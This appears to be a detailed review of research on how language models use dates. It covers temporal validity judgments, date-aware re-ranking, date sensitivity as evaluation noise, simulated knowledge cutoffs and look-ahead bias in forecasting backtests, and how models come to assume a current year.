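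Each judge received a question of the form "As of this date, which document specifies this topic?" and an answer that cited an older RFC. It also received the titles, publication dates and summaries of the older RFC and its replacement, but no statement that one had replaced the other. In one pair, RFC 6312 dates from July 2011 and RFC 6342, which has the same title, from August 2011. Changing only the question's date from late July 2011 to October 2026 therefore turns an answer citing RFC 6312 from correct to incorrect.

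| Judge | Objected after the document had been replaced | Objected before it had been replaced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 of 48 | 3 of 48 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 31 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Qwen2.5 32B (pilot test) | 42 of 48 | 43 of 48 |

The first four judges clearly used the date. In a pilot test on 24 of the pairs, Shah and colleagues showed only the citation, without either document's summary. The difference between the two objection rates fell from 92 to 46 points for Gemini and from 71 to 21 for Claude. This supports the idea that models handle dates much better when the prompt contains the facts they need to compare.

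Missing facts are only part of the explanation. Qwen2.5 32B had both documents and still objected to old citations whatever the date. Adding two worked examples to the prompt cut its mistaken objections from 43 to 5, so it could compare the dates but did not do so without examples. The task also helped the other judges by asking whether the answer was valid on a particular date, a hint that a user's ordinary question does not give.

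An explicit statement about validity can also mislead models. Shah and colleagues added a line from an incomplete record that listed replaced RFCs as still in force. On the 24 affected answers, Gemini's correct objections fell from 23 to 1 and GPT-5.5's from 23 to 9, even though both documents were still in the prompt. Warning the models that the record was incomplete raised the figures to 22 for Gemini and 23 for GPT-5.5. The warning also brought back mistaken objections to RFCs that a newer document had amended but not replaced. The near-perfect switching in the 50-item test therefore depends on correct expiry dates.

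### Ranking documents by date

Another remedy is to keep outdated documents out of the prompt. Ahmed and colleagues built a re-ranker, a program that reorders search results before the model sees them. It scores each document as follows:

s = 0.5 × cos + 0.5 × r + 0.1 × I

Here cos measures how similar the document's meaning is to the question's, and r is the document's year, rescaled so that the oldest document in the index gets 0 and the newest gets 1. I is 1 if the text contains explicit language about one version superseding another, and 0 otherwise. For example, if the index runs from 2010 to 2024 and neither of two documents contains such language, an outdated document from 2018 with a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.45 + 0.29 = 0.74. A current one from 2024 with a similarity of 0.7 scores 0.35 + 0.50 = 0.85 and ranks higher. If the current document were mislabelled as dating from 2010,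 it would score 0.35.

The table shows the share of questions on which the model failed to give the timely answer, first with ordinary search and then with the re-ranker.

| Field and model | Correct dates | No dates |
|---|---|---|
| Law, Qwen2.5 7B | 64% → 54% | 67% → 66% |
| Law, GPT-4o | 70% → 61% | 75% → 71% |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5 7B | 61% → 56% | 60% → 57% |
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 62% → 53% | 49% → 51% |

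With correct dates, the re-ranker reduced these failures by 5 to 10 points, but models still failed on more than half of the questions. (Judging by the number of scored answers, these rates cover all 187 medical and legal questions, including ones the models could not answer closed-book.) Without dates, the re-ranker made little difference. With incorrect dates, it did worse than ordinary search, never putting the up-to-date document first in any of the four fields.

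A model given the newer document may still answer incorrectly if the prompt also includes the older one. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test of two Qwen models in which the prompt always contained the current statement. Replacing an unrelated statement in the prompt with the obsolete one lowered accuracy, and whenever a correct answer became wrong, the model had chosen the obsolete value.

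Some systems use a language model as the re-ranker, and a date alone seems to affect its ranking a great deal. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, had seven models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, sort 100 search results by relevance. They then put a made-up publication date in front of each result and had the model sort them again. The result in last place got 1 January 2025, and each place above it got a date one year earlier, back to 1926 for the top result.

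After the second sort, the ten highest-ranked passages were on average 0.8 to 4.8 years newer, depending on the model and the set of queries. One passage moved 95 places. In another test, the models chose between two passages that people had rated equally relevant. Fang and colleagues then dated the passage the model had chosen 1980 and the other 2025. The models reversed their choice in 9% to 25% of cases on average. Larger models were generally less affected.

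These figures probably overstate the preference for recent text. The best passages were given the oldest dates, so any reshuffling, even a random one, would make the top of the list newer and the bottom older. Likewise, every reversal in the second test counted as a move towards the newer passage, including any that a meaningless change to the prompt might have caused. Giving every passage the same date, or reversing the order of the dates, would have shown how much of the effect was due to recency.

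A design that swaps the labels avoids this problem. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), models chose the better of two answers, one labelled as written in 2025 and the other in 1950, and then chose again with the labels swapped. On a set of everyday questions that ask for an explanation, GPT-4o chose an answer 30 percentage points more often when it was labelled 2025 than when it was labelled 1950, and a Gemini model did so 16 points more often. On creative writing, the differences were 16 and 4 points. The models did not mention the dates in their written reasons.

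So at least some models prefer text with a newer date, yet the dates in the 50-item test had little effect. These findings are compatible because a model can prefer the newer of two texts without knowing when either one stopped being true. Preferring newer text can help with a question about current medical guidance, but it can do harm when the best source is old.

### A year of dates that should not matter

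Before treating a small date effect as a sign that a model understands time, researchers need to know how much its answers change when the date is irrelevant. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) measured this by putting each date in 2024 in turn in the system prompt of nine open models. The questions covered general knowledge, science, mathematics, programming and translation. A check with gpt-oss-120b found no questions whose answers depended on the date.

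| Task | Average gap between best and worst date | Largest gap for any model |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice (three tests) | 2.5 points | 6.1 points |
| School mathematics | 7.8 points | 14.4 points |
| Programming | 4.8 points | 7.3 points |

The largest gaps in multiple choice and mathematics both came from gpt-oss-120b. These gaps compare the best and worst dates in a whole year, and two ordinary days would usually differ by much less. On one general-knowledge test, Llama 3.1 8B's scores on its best and worst dates were 2.1 points apart, but the reported variation implies a standard deviation of only about 0.5 points. Small tests also exaggerate the extremes. The 6.1-point gap comes from a test with 198 questions, so it amounts to 12 answers. The mathematics test has 1,319 questions, but most of the published gaps are exact multiples of 1/132, which suggests that the researchers used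 only about a tenth of the questions.

No date consistently raised or lowered accuracy. The median correlation between the day of the year and accuracy was 0.02. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared two models on the same test, a given date moved both models' accuracy in the same direction 51% of the time, about what chance would produce. One would expect a more consistent effect if the models were reasoning about the date.

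Instead, the date seems to change the answer when the model already considered other answers almost as likely. Llama 3.1 8B assigned its answer an average probability of 84% when it gave the same answer on every date, and 42% when its answer varied. Rewording the system prompt caused as much variation in this model as changing the date. Step-by-step reasoning made it more sensitive, because a small early difference can lead to a different chain of reasoning.

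Developers may not know that their prompts contain a date. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 for the date without supplying one, and it answered correctly. Qwen3 also answered correctly through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, with an empty system prompt and no internet access. Its response attributed the date to the context provided, but Qwen3's own template contains no date, so OpenRouter must have added one. The researchers then tested GPT-5.1 on multiple-choice questions over one week in December 2025. Its scores were identical when they repeated a test on the same day, but differed between days by up to 4 points.

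Zahran and colleagues checked 11 widely used programs and leaderboards for testing models and found that none fixes the date by default. They also found that, across six open models and four tests, switching between two dates from 2024 to 2026 changed a median of 6.6% of answers from right to wrong or the reverse. The score moved by a median of only 2.3 points because most of these changes cancelled out.

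Moving the date by one day changed 4.3% of answers, and changing the batch size (the number of questions the computer processes together) changed 4.2%. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the date had a somewhat larger effect than batch size, but they measured this in only one model on one test. In both results, an irrelevant date is one of the ordinary technical causes of variation in answers.

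Extreme dates can do more damage. Zahran and colleagues used a search program to find the dates that most disturbed each model's output. One date in the year 3846 lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on a general-knowledge test by 36.5 points. The two Llama models tested often refused to answer under such dates, and the refusals sometimes mentioned that the date did not fit the knowledge cutoff, which the models' template prints just above the date. The year alone does not explain the drop, because when the day stayed at 14 July, no year from 1 to 9999 lowered the 8B model's score on the general-knowledge or mathematics test by more than 5.2 points.

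### How large a date effect needs to be

These results suggest roughly how much noise to expect in the 50-item test. If an irrelevant change of date altered 6.6% of answers at random, about three of the 50 would change. Some would move towards the old answer and some away from it, so the applicability gap would usually fall within about 4 points of zero. The large models' gaps of 12 and 14 points are at least three times that, so these models probably do use the date to some extent. The small models' gaps of 4 and 6 points could easily be noise.

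This estimate uses a rate of change taken from other models and tasks. A direct control would use two evaluation dates before the guidance expired, such as 1 March and 1 April 2024 in the *Chevron* example. Any difference between the answers at the two dates would show how much they vary when the correct answer stays the same. Ahmed and colleagues did not include such a pair.

Larger samples reduce the problem. Wallat and colleagues added dates to prompts about more than 2,000 changed facts, and random flips would rarely move an average over that many questions by even 2 points. They found larger gains, but adding any extra line of text might have produced them. Testing a line with an irrelevant date would help to rule this out.

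The re-ranking study's choices between equally relevant passages are more vulnerable to noise, because a meaningless change can easily alter a close decision. The same applies to anecdotes in which someone edits the date in a prompt and the model changes its answer. One changed answer is weak evidence unless the model keeps its original answer under several other dates that should make no difference.

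## Asking a model to answer as if it were an earlier date

A prompt can also instruct a model to ignore what it knows from after a given date. For example, "your memory ends on December 31, 2017" sets a *simulated knowledge cutoff*, earlier than the real one. The prompt contains no document, so the conflict is between the date and the model's parametric memory.

Economists often use such instructions in backtests, which measure forecasting skill by having a model "forecast" events that have already happened. A model trained on data up to 2024 may have read about the outcome of a 2015 event. If it uses that knowledge, its forecast looks better than it should, an error called *look-ahead bias*. Telling the model to ignore everything after the forecast date is far cheaper than training a new model only on older text.

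### Facts, word meanings and consequences

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, tested the instruction on three sets of questions:

- 675 yes-or-no questions about facts that have changed, such as whether people in India can use TikTok.
- 303 words that are new or have changed their meaning. With a cutoff around 2010, "TikTok" should mean the sound of a clock.
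- 689 questions whose answers depend on a later event that the question does not mention. In one, the model has a cutoff of 2018 and must predict the year of the Tokyo Olympics. The pandemic delayed the Games until 2021, but someone in 2018 would have said 2020.

They asked each question with and without the instruction. For facts and consequences, they counted the instruction as successful if the model changed its answer. The instruction succeeded about 82.5% of the time for facts, 70.0% for word meanings and 19.2% for consequences, averaged across DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o and two wordings. The table adds two models that write a reasoning trace before answering. Each range covers the two wordings.

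| Model | Facts | Word meanings | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.4–81.6% | 57.1–57.8% | 12.5–15.2% |
| GPT-4o | 85.5–86.5% | 69.3–74.6% | 14.4–20.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 84.1–84.6% | 66.7% | 70.1–72.3% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 88.7–89.9% | 56.8–61.7% | 47.8–53.3% |

Reasoning models did far better on consequences but not on word meanings. R1 and V3 provide the most useful comparison because DeepSeek trained both from the same base model. Both prompt wordings forbade any explanation in the reply, so V3 and GPT-4o had to answer immediately.

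The rate for word meanings is less impressive than it looks. A program converted each definition into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the instruction succeeded if

cos(w, old) / [cos(w, old) + cos(w, new)] > cos(n, old) / [cos(n, old) + cos(n, new)]

Here w is the model's definition with the instruction, n is its definition without it, and "old" and "new" are the reference definitions for before and after the cutoff. cos measures how similar two definitions are. Suppose the instruction raises a definition's similarity to the old meaning from 0.30 to 0.32, while its similarity to the new meaning stays at 0.80. The ratio rises from 0.27 to 0.29, which counts as a success even though the model still gives the new meaning. If the instruction only changed the wording at random, about half the definitions would pass.

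### What a changed answer proves

The instruction does not change the model's weights, so it does not erase any knowledge. A changed answer shows that the instruction affected the output, but later knowledge may still have contributed to it. A model could answer "2020" to the Olympics question by reasoning from the four-year cycle, as someone in 2018 would. It could also recall the postponement and work out what people had expected before it. The strong results of reasoning models may come partly from this second route, which uses the knowledge they were instructed to ignore.

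One published test item seems to require knowledge from after its 2010 cutoff. It asks which country hosted the 2015 Africa Cup of Nations and expects "Morocco", the original host, instead of Equatorial Guinea, which replaced it. But African football's governing body did not choose Morocco until January 2011. Another item treats "yes" as the present-day answer to whether Greenland is part of the European Economic Community, which Greenland left in 1985.

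Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, state the general difficulty formally. The researcher wants to know Y*, the answer that a model trained only on data up to time t would give, but can observe only Y:

Y* = argmax S(y; Q, θₜ)

Y = argmax S(y; Q, P, θ)

S is the score a model gives to a possible answer y, and argmax picks the answer with the highest score. Q is the question, P is the instruction to ignore later data, θₜ is the weights trained on data up to t, and θ is the weights trained on all the data. Y* may or may not equal Y. A correct forecast may come from skill or memory, and a wrong one may be a genuine mistake or an imitation of a less informed forecaster.

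Lopez-Lira and colleagues conclude that answers given under such an instruction reveal nothing about Y*. This is true if one assumes nothing else about the model, but the answers can still show that the instruction has failed. A model that gives exact figures from after the simulated cutoff must be using later knowledge. A wrong answer or a refusal is much weaker evidence that the instruction has worked.

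### Having the model recall before it answers

In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the instruction by having the model write a sentence or two before answering. In *Self-Recall*, the model states its cutoff, for example "My knowledge is limited to information publicly available up to December 31, 2004." In *Question-Recall*, it writes one sentence about relevant facts and their years, or says that nothing relevant had happened by the cutoff. The researchers compared these prompts with the original instruction and with a version that added "Let's think step by step". The table shows how often models chose the expected answer from four options on the questions about consequences.

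| Model | Original instruction | Step by step | Self-Recall | Question-Recall | Self-Recall, then Question-Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.0% | 32.6% | 53.2% | 43.6% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o | 50.5% | 25.1% | 64.6% | 55.1% | 66.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.6% | 61.2% | 68.4% | 68.9% | 70.2% |

Using both recall steps raised the rate by 9 to 20 points. On facts, the combination gained 12 points for Llama and 10 for GPT-4o but lost 2 for gpt-oss-120b. On word meanings, it gained 0.3 to 4.3 points.

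Thinking step by step halved GPT-4o's score, although the reasoning models had done very well in the earlier test. Asai and colleagues suggest that open-ended reasoning brings up later facts, which then determine the answer. In one of their examples, the question was when YouTube's Partner Program launched, with a cutoff of 2005. Thinking step by step, the model wrote that the program launched in 2007 and gave that as its answer. After Self-Recall, it chose "Never launched", the expected answer. So writing more before answering does not help by itself. R1 and o3 may do better because their training taught them to check their reasoning against the instructions, but neither study tested this.

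GPT-4o's starting score is surprisingly high. Gao, Zhang and colleagues had reported 14.4% for the same model and instruction, counting any changed answer as a success, while Asai and colleagues got 56.7% with that scoring. Asai and colleagues kept only questions that all three of their models answered correctly without a cutoff, which may account for part of the difference. The number of options may also have differed, and more options give a model more ways to change its answer. The 2025 paper describes two-option questions, but its published prompt for writing the third set specifies four. The gains within the 2026 study are therefore more informative than comparisons between the two studies.

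Asai and colleagues also built a test of 900 historical events whose years Llama 3.3 70B could state correctly. They asked whether each event had ever occurred, with cutoffs from zero to nine years before it. The original instruction succeeded in 67.3% of cases with the cutoff in the year of the event and 74.9% with it nine years earlier. Across all cutoffs, the two recall steps raised the average success rate from 72.0% to 89.5%. But the correct answer was always "no", so a prompt that made the model say "no" more often would also have scored well. The test should also have included events from before the cutoff, for which the correct answer is "yes".

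### Economic figures the model already knows

Lopez-Lira and colleagues first measured how much GPT-4o remembered. Its answers for monthly US unemployment rates from 1990 to September 2023 were off by an average of 0.03 percentage points, compared with 0.26 points for the months after its training data ended. They then told it to use no information from after 2010 and asked for quarterly US GDP growth. The table shows the results for quarters from 2011 to 2023.

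| Where the instruction appeared | Answers | Refusals | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 50 | 1 | 0.05 points |
| User's message only | 18 | 32 | 0.61 points |
| Both | 13 | 38 | 0.59 points |

The instruction had almost no effect when it was only in the system prompt. Putting it in the user's message made the model refuse most questions and answer the rest much less accurately. The paper's abstract says that instructions "fail to prevent recall-level accuracy", but for GDP this is true of only one of the three placements.

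The results for the S&P 500 stock index support the abstract better. With a simulated cutoff of 31 December 2015, GPT-4o gave closing values for later days, up to 2023, with an average error of 0.03%, which no forecaster could achieve from 2015. When the simulated cutoff was instead always the day before the one in question, the average error was 0.81%. This is weaker evidence, because a model could comply with the cutoff and still get a low error by recalling the previous day's value and assuming little change. For days after its real cutoff, GPT-4o's error was only 0.64% when it was given the two previous closing values.

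### Changing the date of a forecast

In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) devised a way to look for later knowledge in a model's forecasts, rather than in its recall of published figures. In one prompt, they tell the model to use no knowledge from after 15 May 2002 except the statistics supplied. They then give today's date as 15 May 2005, supply the US Federal Reserve's interest rate, economic growth and inflation, and ask for the interest rate a year later. A second prompt has the same numbers and cutoff but gives today's date as 15 February 2030.

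A model that followed the instruction would know nothing about either 2005 or 2030 beyond the numbers in the prompt, so its forecasts should be about the same. The researchers collected 100 forecasts for each date and compared the two sets using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|, over all values x

F₁(x) is the share of forecasts at or below x for the real date, and F₂(x) is the share for the fake date. D is 0 if the two sets have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap. They reshuffled the forecasts between the two sets 10,000 times to check whether a difference could be due to chance.

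They repeated this for 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, forecasting interest rates, inflation and growth with Kimi K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1. None of the models passed. In one reply to the 2005 prompt, Kimi K2 claimed to rely only on information up to May 2002 and forecast a rate of 5.0% for May 2006, which was the actual rate. A single correct forecast could be luck, so the comparison of distributions is better evidence.

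Failing the test doesn't prove look-ahead bias, because a model may respond to the date for some other reason. The prompt also gives a current date three years after the cutoff, and a model might treat that later date as the real limit. Eliseev and Seleznev therefore tested a version in which the two dates coincide, and all three models failed that too. They also compared forecasts for different future dates, none of which the models could know about. The differences were mostly smaller than those between real and fake dates, so sensitivity to dates in general probably explains only part of the result.

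In *Total Recall?*, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) report "suggestive evidence" of the same problem in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model's estimate of an economic figure for one period seemed to draw on figures for later periods, even when it was prompted to ignore them.

### A recall query that contains only a name and a date

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, measure memory separately from the forecast. They give Llama 3.3 70B a company's name, its stock-market ticker and a date, and ask whether the share price went up or down that day. The prompt contains no news, and the model must answer "up", "down" or "unknown". Their measure, *lookahead propensity*, is the total probability of the two definite answers:

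LAP = P(up) + P(down)

The probability of "up" for Kodak on 29 July 2020 was about 0.9999. The company had announced a large government loan the day before, and its shares rose by as much as 318%. A model given the Kodak headline and asked to predict the share price might just be recalling the rise.

The model's training data end in December 2023. For dates before then, LAP was at least 0.95 in about 23% of cases and almost zero in 42%. For dates in 2024, it was below 0.0001 in all 7,806 cases. This drop is strong evidence that the definite answers depend on the training data, but not that they are accurate memories. A model could give a definite answer because it has read a lot about the period, and LAP is high whether the answer is right or wrong. The definite answers did contain some real information, since a shift from "unknown" to a certain "up" was associated with a return about 0.26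 percentage points higher.

To find out whether memory affects forecasts, Gao, Jiang and Yan had the model classify news headlines as good, neutral or bad for the share price, and fitted this equation:

next-day return = β₁ × forecast + β₂ × LAP + β₃ × (forecast × LAP) + error

If β₃ is positive, forecasts predict returns better when the model answers that it remembers the day. Before the cutoff, moving the forecast up one step, such as from neutral to good, was associated with a return 0.21 points higher. When LAP was one standard deviation higher, that difference grew by 0.067 points, or about a third. This is consistent with look-ahead bias, but it could also arise because headlines are more informative on heavily reported days, which the model is most likely to remember.

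The extra effect disappeared in 2024, which the researchers take as confirmation. But LAP was almost zero throughout that year, so it varied too little for the equation to show much of an effect. The forecasting prompts also didn't tell the model to ignore later events, so the study measures the problem that simulated cutoffs are meant to solve, not how well they solve it.

### Ignoring the year in the question

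A simulated cutoff can work only if the model takes account of years, and sometimes it ignores even a year named in the question. In *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025) asked a small Mistral model who was prime minister of Pakistan in 1992. It correctly answered Nawaz Sharif, but gave the same answer for 1970, 1995 and 2010.

They then tested six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 8B, on 3,000 questions drawn from the New York Times archive, each ending with a year. With the year removed, the models still correctly answered 51% to 61% of the questions they had got right with it. Some questions describe an event so specifically that the year adds nothing, so answering correctly without it isn't always a fault.

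Changing the year is a more direct test. When the researchers moved it by one year in either direction, the share of GPT-4's replies that matched the original answer fell from 43.1% to 13.3%. For Jamba 1.5, the least affected model, it fell from 38.5% to 21.7%. The year therefore mattered much more than the Pakistan example suggests. Some of the replies that still matched may also be correct, since many officeholders and athletes stay in the same post or team for more than a year. The published scores for one-year and ten-year shifts are identical in five of the six models, which suggests a copying error, so they are weak evidence of how the size of the shift matters.

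Models also had trouble with relative dates. When the researchers replaced dates such as "in 2006" with phrases such as "17 years ago", models missed 28% to 50% of the questions they had answered correctly before, although all of them could do the subtraction when asked directly. The researchers calculated the number of years from what each model gave as the current year, so an error about the current year should not explain the losses. But any rewording changes some answers, and these figures leave out the questions that models got right only after the change.

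How a model processes the question year internally is a separate question, and so is how it responds to a prompt that states a different current year without asking it to forget anything.

### Why a date changes direct answers more than inferences

The year in the instruction is a useful cue for direct questions about facts that have changed. Officeholders often appear in training text alongside the years they served, so naming 2022 makes "Joe Biden" a more likely answer to a question about the US president. The model can give the older answer without working out what else people knew in 2022.

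The Olympics question is harder because the instruction doesn't specify which memories to ignore. The model has to infer that the pandemic changed the date of the Games, that the pandemic came after 2018, and that the Games would otherwise have taken place in 2020. If it misses any of these steps, it may give the familiar answer, "2021". This explanation is consistent with the better results from reasoning models and from Question-Recall, which makes the model consider relevant events and their years before it answers.

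Answering as if it were an earlier date also requires the model to know when things happened, which models are often bad at. In tests by Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues, GPT-4 gave the correct year for 77.0% of major historical events. When two events came from the same year, it ordered them correctly only 53.5% of the time, barely better than guessing. It correctly answered 31.4% of questions such as which award a person received in 2008, but only 16.5% were answered correctly both in that form and when the question asked for the year instead.

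Even a correct date for an event may not be enough, because people often learn about the event later. Crane and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet often placed the release of economic statistics too early and mixed the first published GDP figures with later revisions. They suggest that training text often doesn't make clear when it was written or which version of a figure it refers to. A model that recalls data this way can't reliably separate what people knew on a given day from what they learned afterwards.

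The size of the gap between direct questions and inferences is uncertain. It averaged more than 60 points in the 2025 study. With the original instruction and the same looser scoring, it was only 8 to 17 points in the tests by Asai and colleagues, though all three models still did worse on inferences.

Economic forecasts are inferences of this kind, and they can depend on many later events that no instruction lists. Lopez-Lira and colleagues therefore recommend testing forecasts on events after the model's real cutoff, or using models trained only on older text. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias in LLMs* (Merchant and Levy, 2025) proposes an alternative that takes less computation than training such a model. It adjusts a large model's next-token scores using two small models, one trained on the material to forget and the other on material to keep. This greatly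 reduced a Google model's recall of company mergers it had memorised. But the method does not change the large model's weights, so knowledge of later events could still affect its answers in ways that a test of those mergers would not reveal.

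## What year a model assumes, and whether telling it helps

The answer to "Which team does Soto play for?" depends on the date. If the prompt doesn't give one, a model's answer reflects some assumption about what it is. Models often answer as if the date were earlier than their knowledge cutoff, though the cutoff would be a sensible guess.

### Why knowledge can end before the announced cutoff

The training data is part of the reason. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) distinguished the cutoff a developer reports from the *effective cutoff*, the date of the version of a source that best matches what the model learned. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured each model's perplexity on every version. Perplexity is lower when the model predicts the text better, so the month with the lowest perplexity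 is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

The training data for RedPajama, an open model, included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but its effective cutoff was around the middle of 2019. Researchers who searched the data found that over 80% of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023. One cause is that even a web crawl made in 2023 picks up Wikipedia text from as far back as 2016. The other is that programs for removing duplicates miss copies that differ only slightly.

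The effective cutoff of the Pythia models depended on how many copies of Wikipedia were in their training data. Models trained on three copies of the March 2020 Wikipedia had an effective cutoff of that month, while versions trained on deduplicated data had an earlier one.

Perplexity can be calculated only for models whose probabilities are available. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) instead asked models 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events from 2021 to 2025, and used a statistical method to find the dates after which the models' scores dropped. The table compares those dates with the cutoffs stated by the developers and in the models' own answers.

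| Model | Developer's cutoff | Model's own answer | Detected drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok 3 | November 2024 | October 2023 | December 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

OpenAI's documentation gives June 2024 as the cutoff for gpt-oss. A model's statement about its cutoff is a poor guide. The detected drops are better, but they can also mislead, because a model may refuse to discuss events that its training data cover. Such refusals lower its score without showing a lack of knowledge.

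Pęzik and colleagues suggest that two drops in one model may correspond to different stages of training. However, 13 of the 35 models, from nine companies, have a drop in the same two weeks of February 2023. It seems unlikely that nine companies' training schedules happened to line up so closely. The questions may have become harder at that point, or the companies may have used similar web data.

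### Old answers from models that have newer ones

Models also give outdated answers when they could give newer ones. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) used Wikipedia tables to write 20,148 questions, each with at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. They compared each model's replies with the correct answers for every year. Llama 2 70B, whose training data end in September 2022, matched the 2019 answers best.

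Each reply received a score from 0 to 100 for its word overlap with the correct answer. Llama 2 scored 17.2 against the 2022 answers. Adding "as of year 2022, the answer is" and five example questions with 2022 answers to the prompt raised this to 27.4. Fine-tuning (further training) on questions with 2022 answers raised it to 27.9, even though the prompts contained no year.

Two checks suggest that the fine-tuning mostly brought out facts the model already had, rather than teaching it new ones. The researchers chose training questions that the model could sometimes answer correctly, and its accuracy improved no more on test questions resembling them than on others. Fine-tuning on answers from randomly chosen years also did not move the model towards 2022. The prompting result is harder to attribute to the date, because the examples also showed the model what kind of answer to give.

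Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2025) compared question formats in *When Facts Change: Probing LLMs on Evolving Knowledge with evolveQA*. They wrote 922 questions from dated announcements about Amazon and Microsoft cloud services and from World Health Organization reports on disease outbreaks. One question is how many of Amazon's cloud regions support its search service, Kendra. For each of 12 models, the correct answer was the latest one from before that model's cutoff.

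With open questions, the models gave the current answer 12% to 51% of the time and an outdated one 23% to 55% of the time. With multiple choice, they were right 53% to 76% of the time. When models had given an outdated answer to an open question, they chose the current answer in the multiple-choice version 45% of the time for questions about Amazon, 41% for Microsoft and 32% for outbreaks.

Nakshatri and colleagues conclude that the models have the newer knowledge but do not give it priority. That is probably true of some questions, but the percentages overstate how many. A model guessing among four options would be right 25% of the time. Multiple-choice questions were also harder when the options included an answer that had once been correct. On the Amazon questions, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy was 63% overall and 48% when the options included such an answer.

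### The year a model states and the year its verbs imply

These experiments infer the assumed date from answers about changing facts. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) tried to measure it more directly, in two ways.

The *declarative year* is the year the model gives when asked. The researchers use ten prompts, such as "As of today, what is the year?", and round the average of the replies to the nearest whole year. Models without post-training receive unfinished sentences instead, such as "Today, the year is".

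The *associative year* comes from verb tense. The model continues the words "In [year] there", and the researchers read the probabilities of five possible next words:

associative year = the first year y for which p(was) + p(were) < p(is) + p(are) + p(will)

They count present and future verbs together because English often uses the present tense for future events. The following probabilities are invented to show the calculation, and they do not add up to 1 because other words could also come next.

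| Prompt | "was" or "were" | "is", "are" or "will" |
|---|---|---|
| In 2020 there | 0.85 | 0.08 |
| In 2022 there | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| In 2023 there | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| In 2024 there | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| In 2026 there | 0.14 | 0.79 |

The associative year here is 2024, the first year for which present and future verbs are more probable than past ones. If the same model answered "2023" to nine of the ten direct prompts and "2022" to the other, the average would be 2022.9 and the declarative year would be 2023. Suppose a system prompt gives the current year as 2030. A model that applied this date throughout would state 2030 and write "In 2026 there was". If the model stated 2030 but its verb probabilities stayed as in the table, only its declarative year would have changed.

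### How each year arises in training

In 13 models that had only been pre-trained, the associative year differed from the training cutoff year by 0.85 years on average and never by more than two. It was too early in eight models, too late in one and exact in four. The perplexity method was off by 2.71 years on average, but the comparison is a little unfair to this older method, which identifies the version of Wikipedia that a model learned best. For RedPajama it gave 2019, which reflects what was in the training data, even though that data ended in 2023.

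van Adrichem and colleagues traced the development of both years in OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. Its pre-training has two stages, and the associative year moved from 2021 to 2023 between them in the 1-billion-parameter model and from 2022 to 2024 in the 7-billion one. Simple counts of the training text moved in the same direction. When the researchers counted which verbs followed the exact words "In [year] there", the switch to present and future verbs came in 2020 in the first stage's data and 2024 in the second's. The associative year stayed close to its final pre-training value through post-training.

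The stated year became stable only during post-training. At the end of pre-training, the smaller model's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years, and it gave its chosen year a probability of only about 6%. After instruction tuning, it answered every prompt with 2023, the most common year in the instruction data, and gave that answer an average probability of 60%.

The researchers repeated the tuning with altered data to separate the effect of learning to follow instructions from the effect of the years in the examples. When they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, the model consistently answered 2021. When they shifted all the years in the examples by a fixed amount, the year the model gave shifted with them. Instruction tuning therefore made the answers consistent, and the years in the examples largely determined which year the model gave.

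### Three ways of changing the year

The researchers then tried to move both years to a target in the 1-billion-parameter model. They used three methods:

- A system prompt reading "The current year is [target year]".
- Instruction tuning on examples whose years had been shifted.
- Weight editing, which changes a small part of the model's weights to alter particular associations. One edit changed the continuation of "The current year is", and another changed which tense follows which year.

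Each cell gives the declarative year and then the associative year.

| Target | System prompt | Shifted examples | Edit to the stated year | Edit to verb tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 2005, 2020 | 2005, 2020 | 2005, 2023 | 2023, 1999 |
| 2017 | 2017, 2020 | 2017, 2020 | 2017, 2022 | 2022, 2017 |
| 2029 | 2029, 2029 | 2030, 2029 | 2029, 2022 | 2023, 2029 |
| 2058 | 2058, 2030 | 2058, 2050 | 2058, 2022 | 2023, 2060 |
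| 2223 | 2223, 2023 | 2223, 2022 | 2223, 2020 | 2022, 2223 |

Every method could set the stated year. Only the edit to verb tense brought the associative year close to all eight targets, including three not shown here, but it left the stated year at 2022 or 2023. Combining this edit with one that sets the stated year might change both years in one model, but the paper doesn't report testing this.

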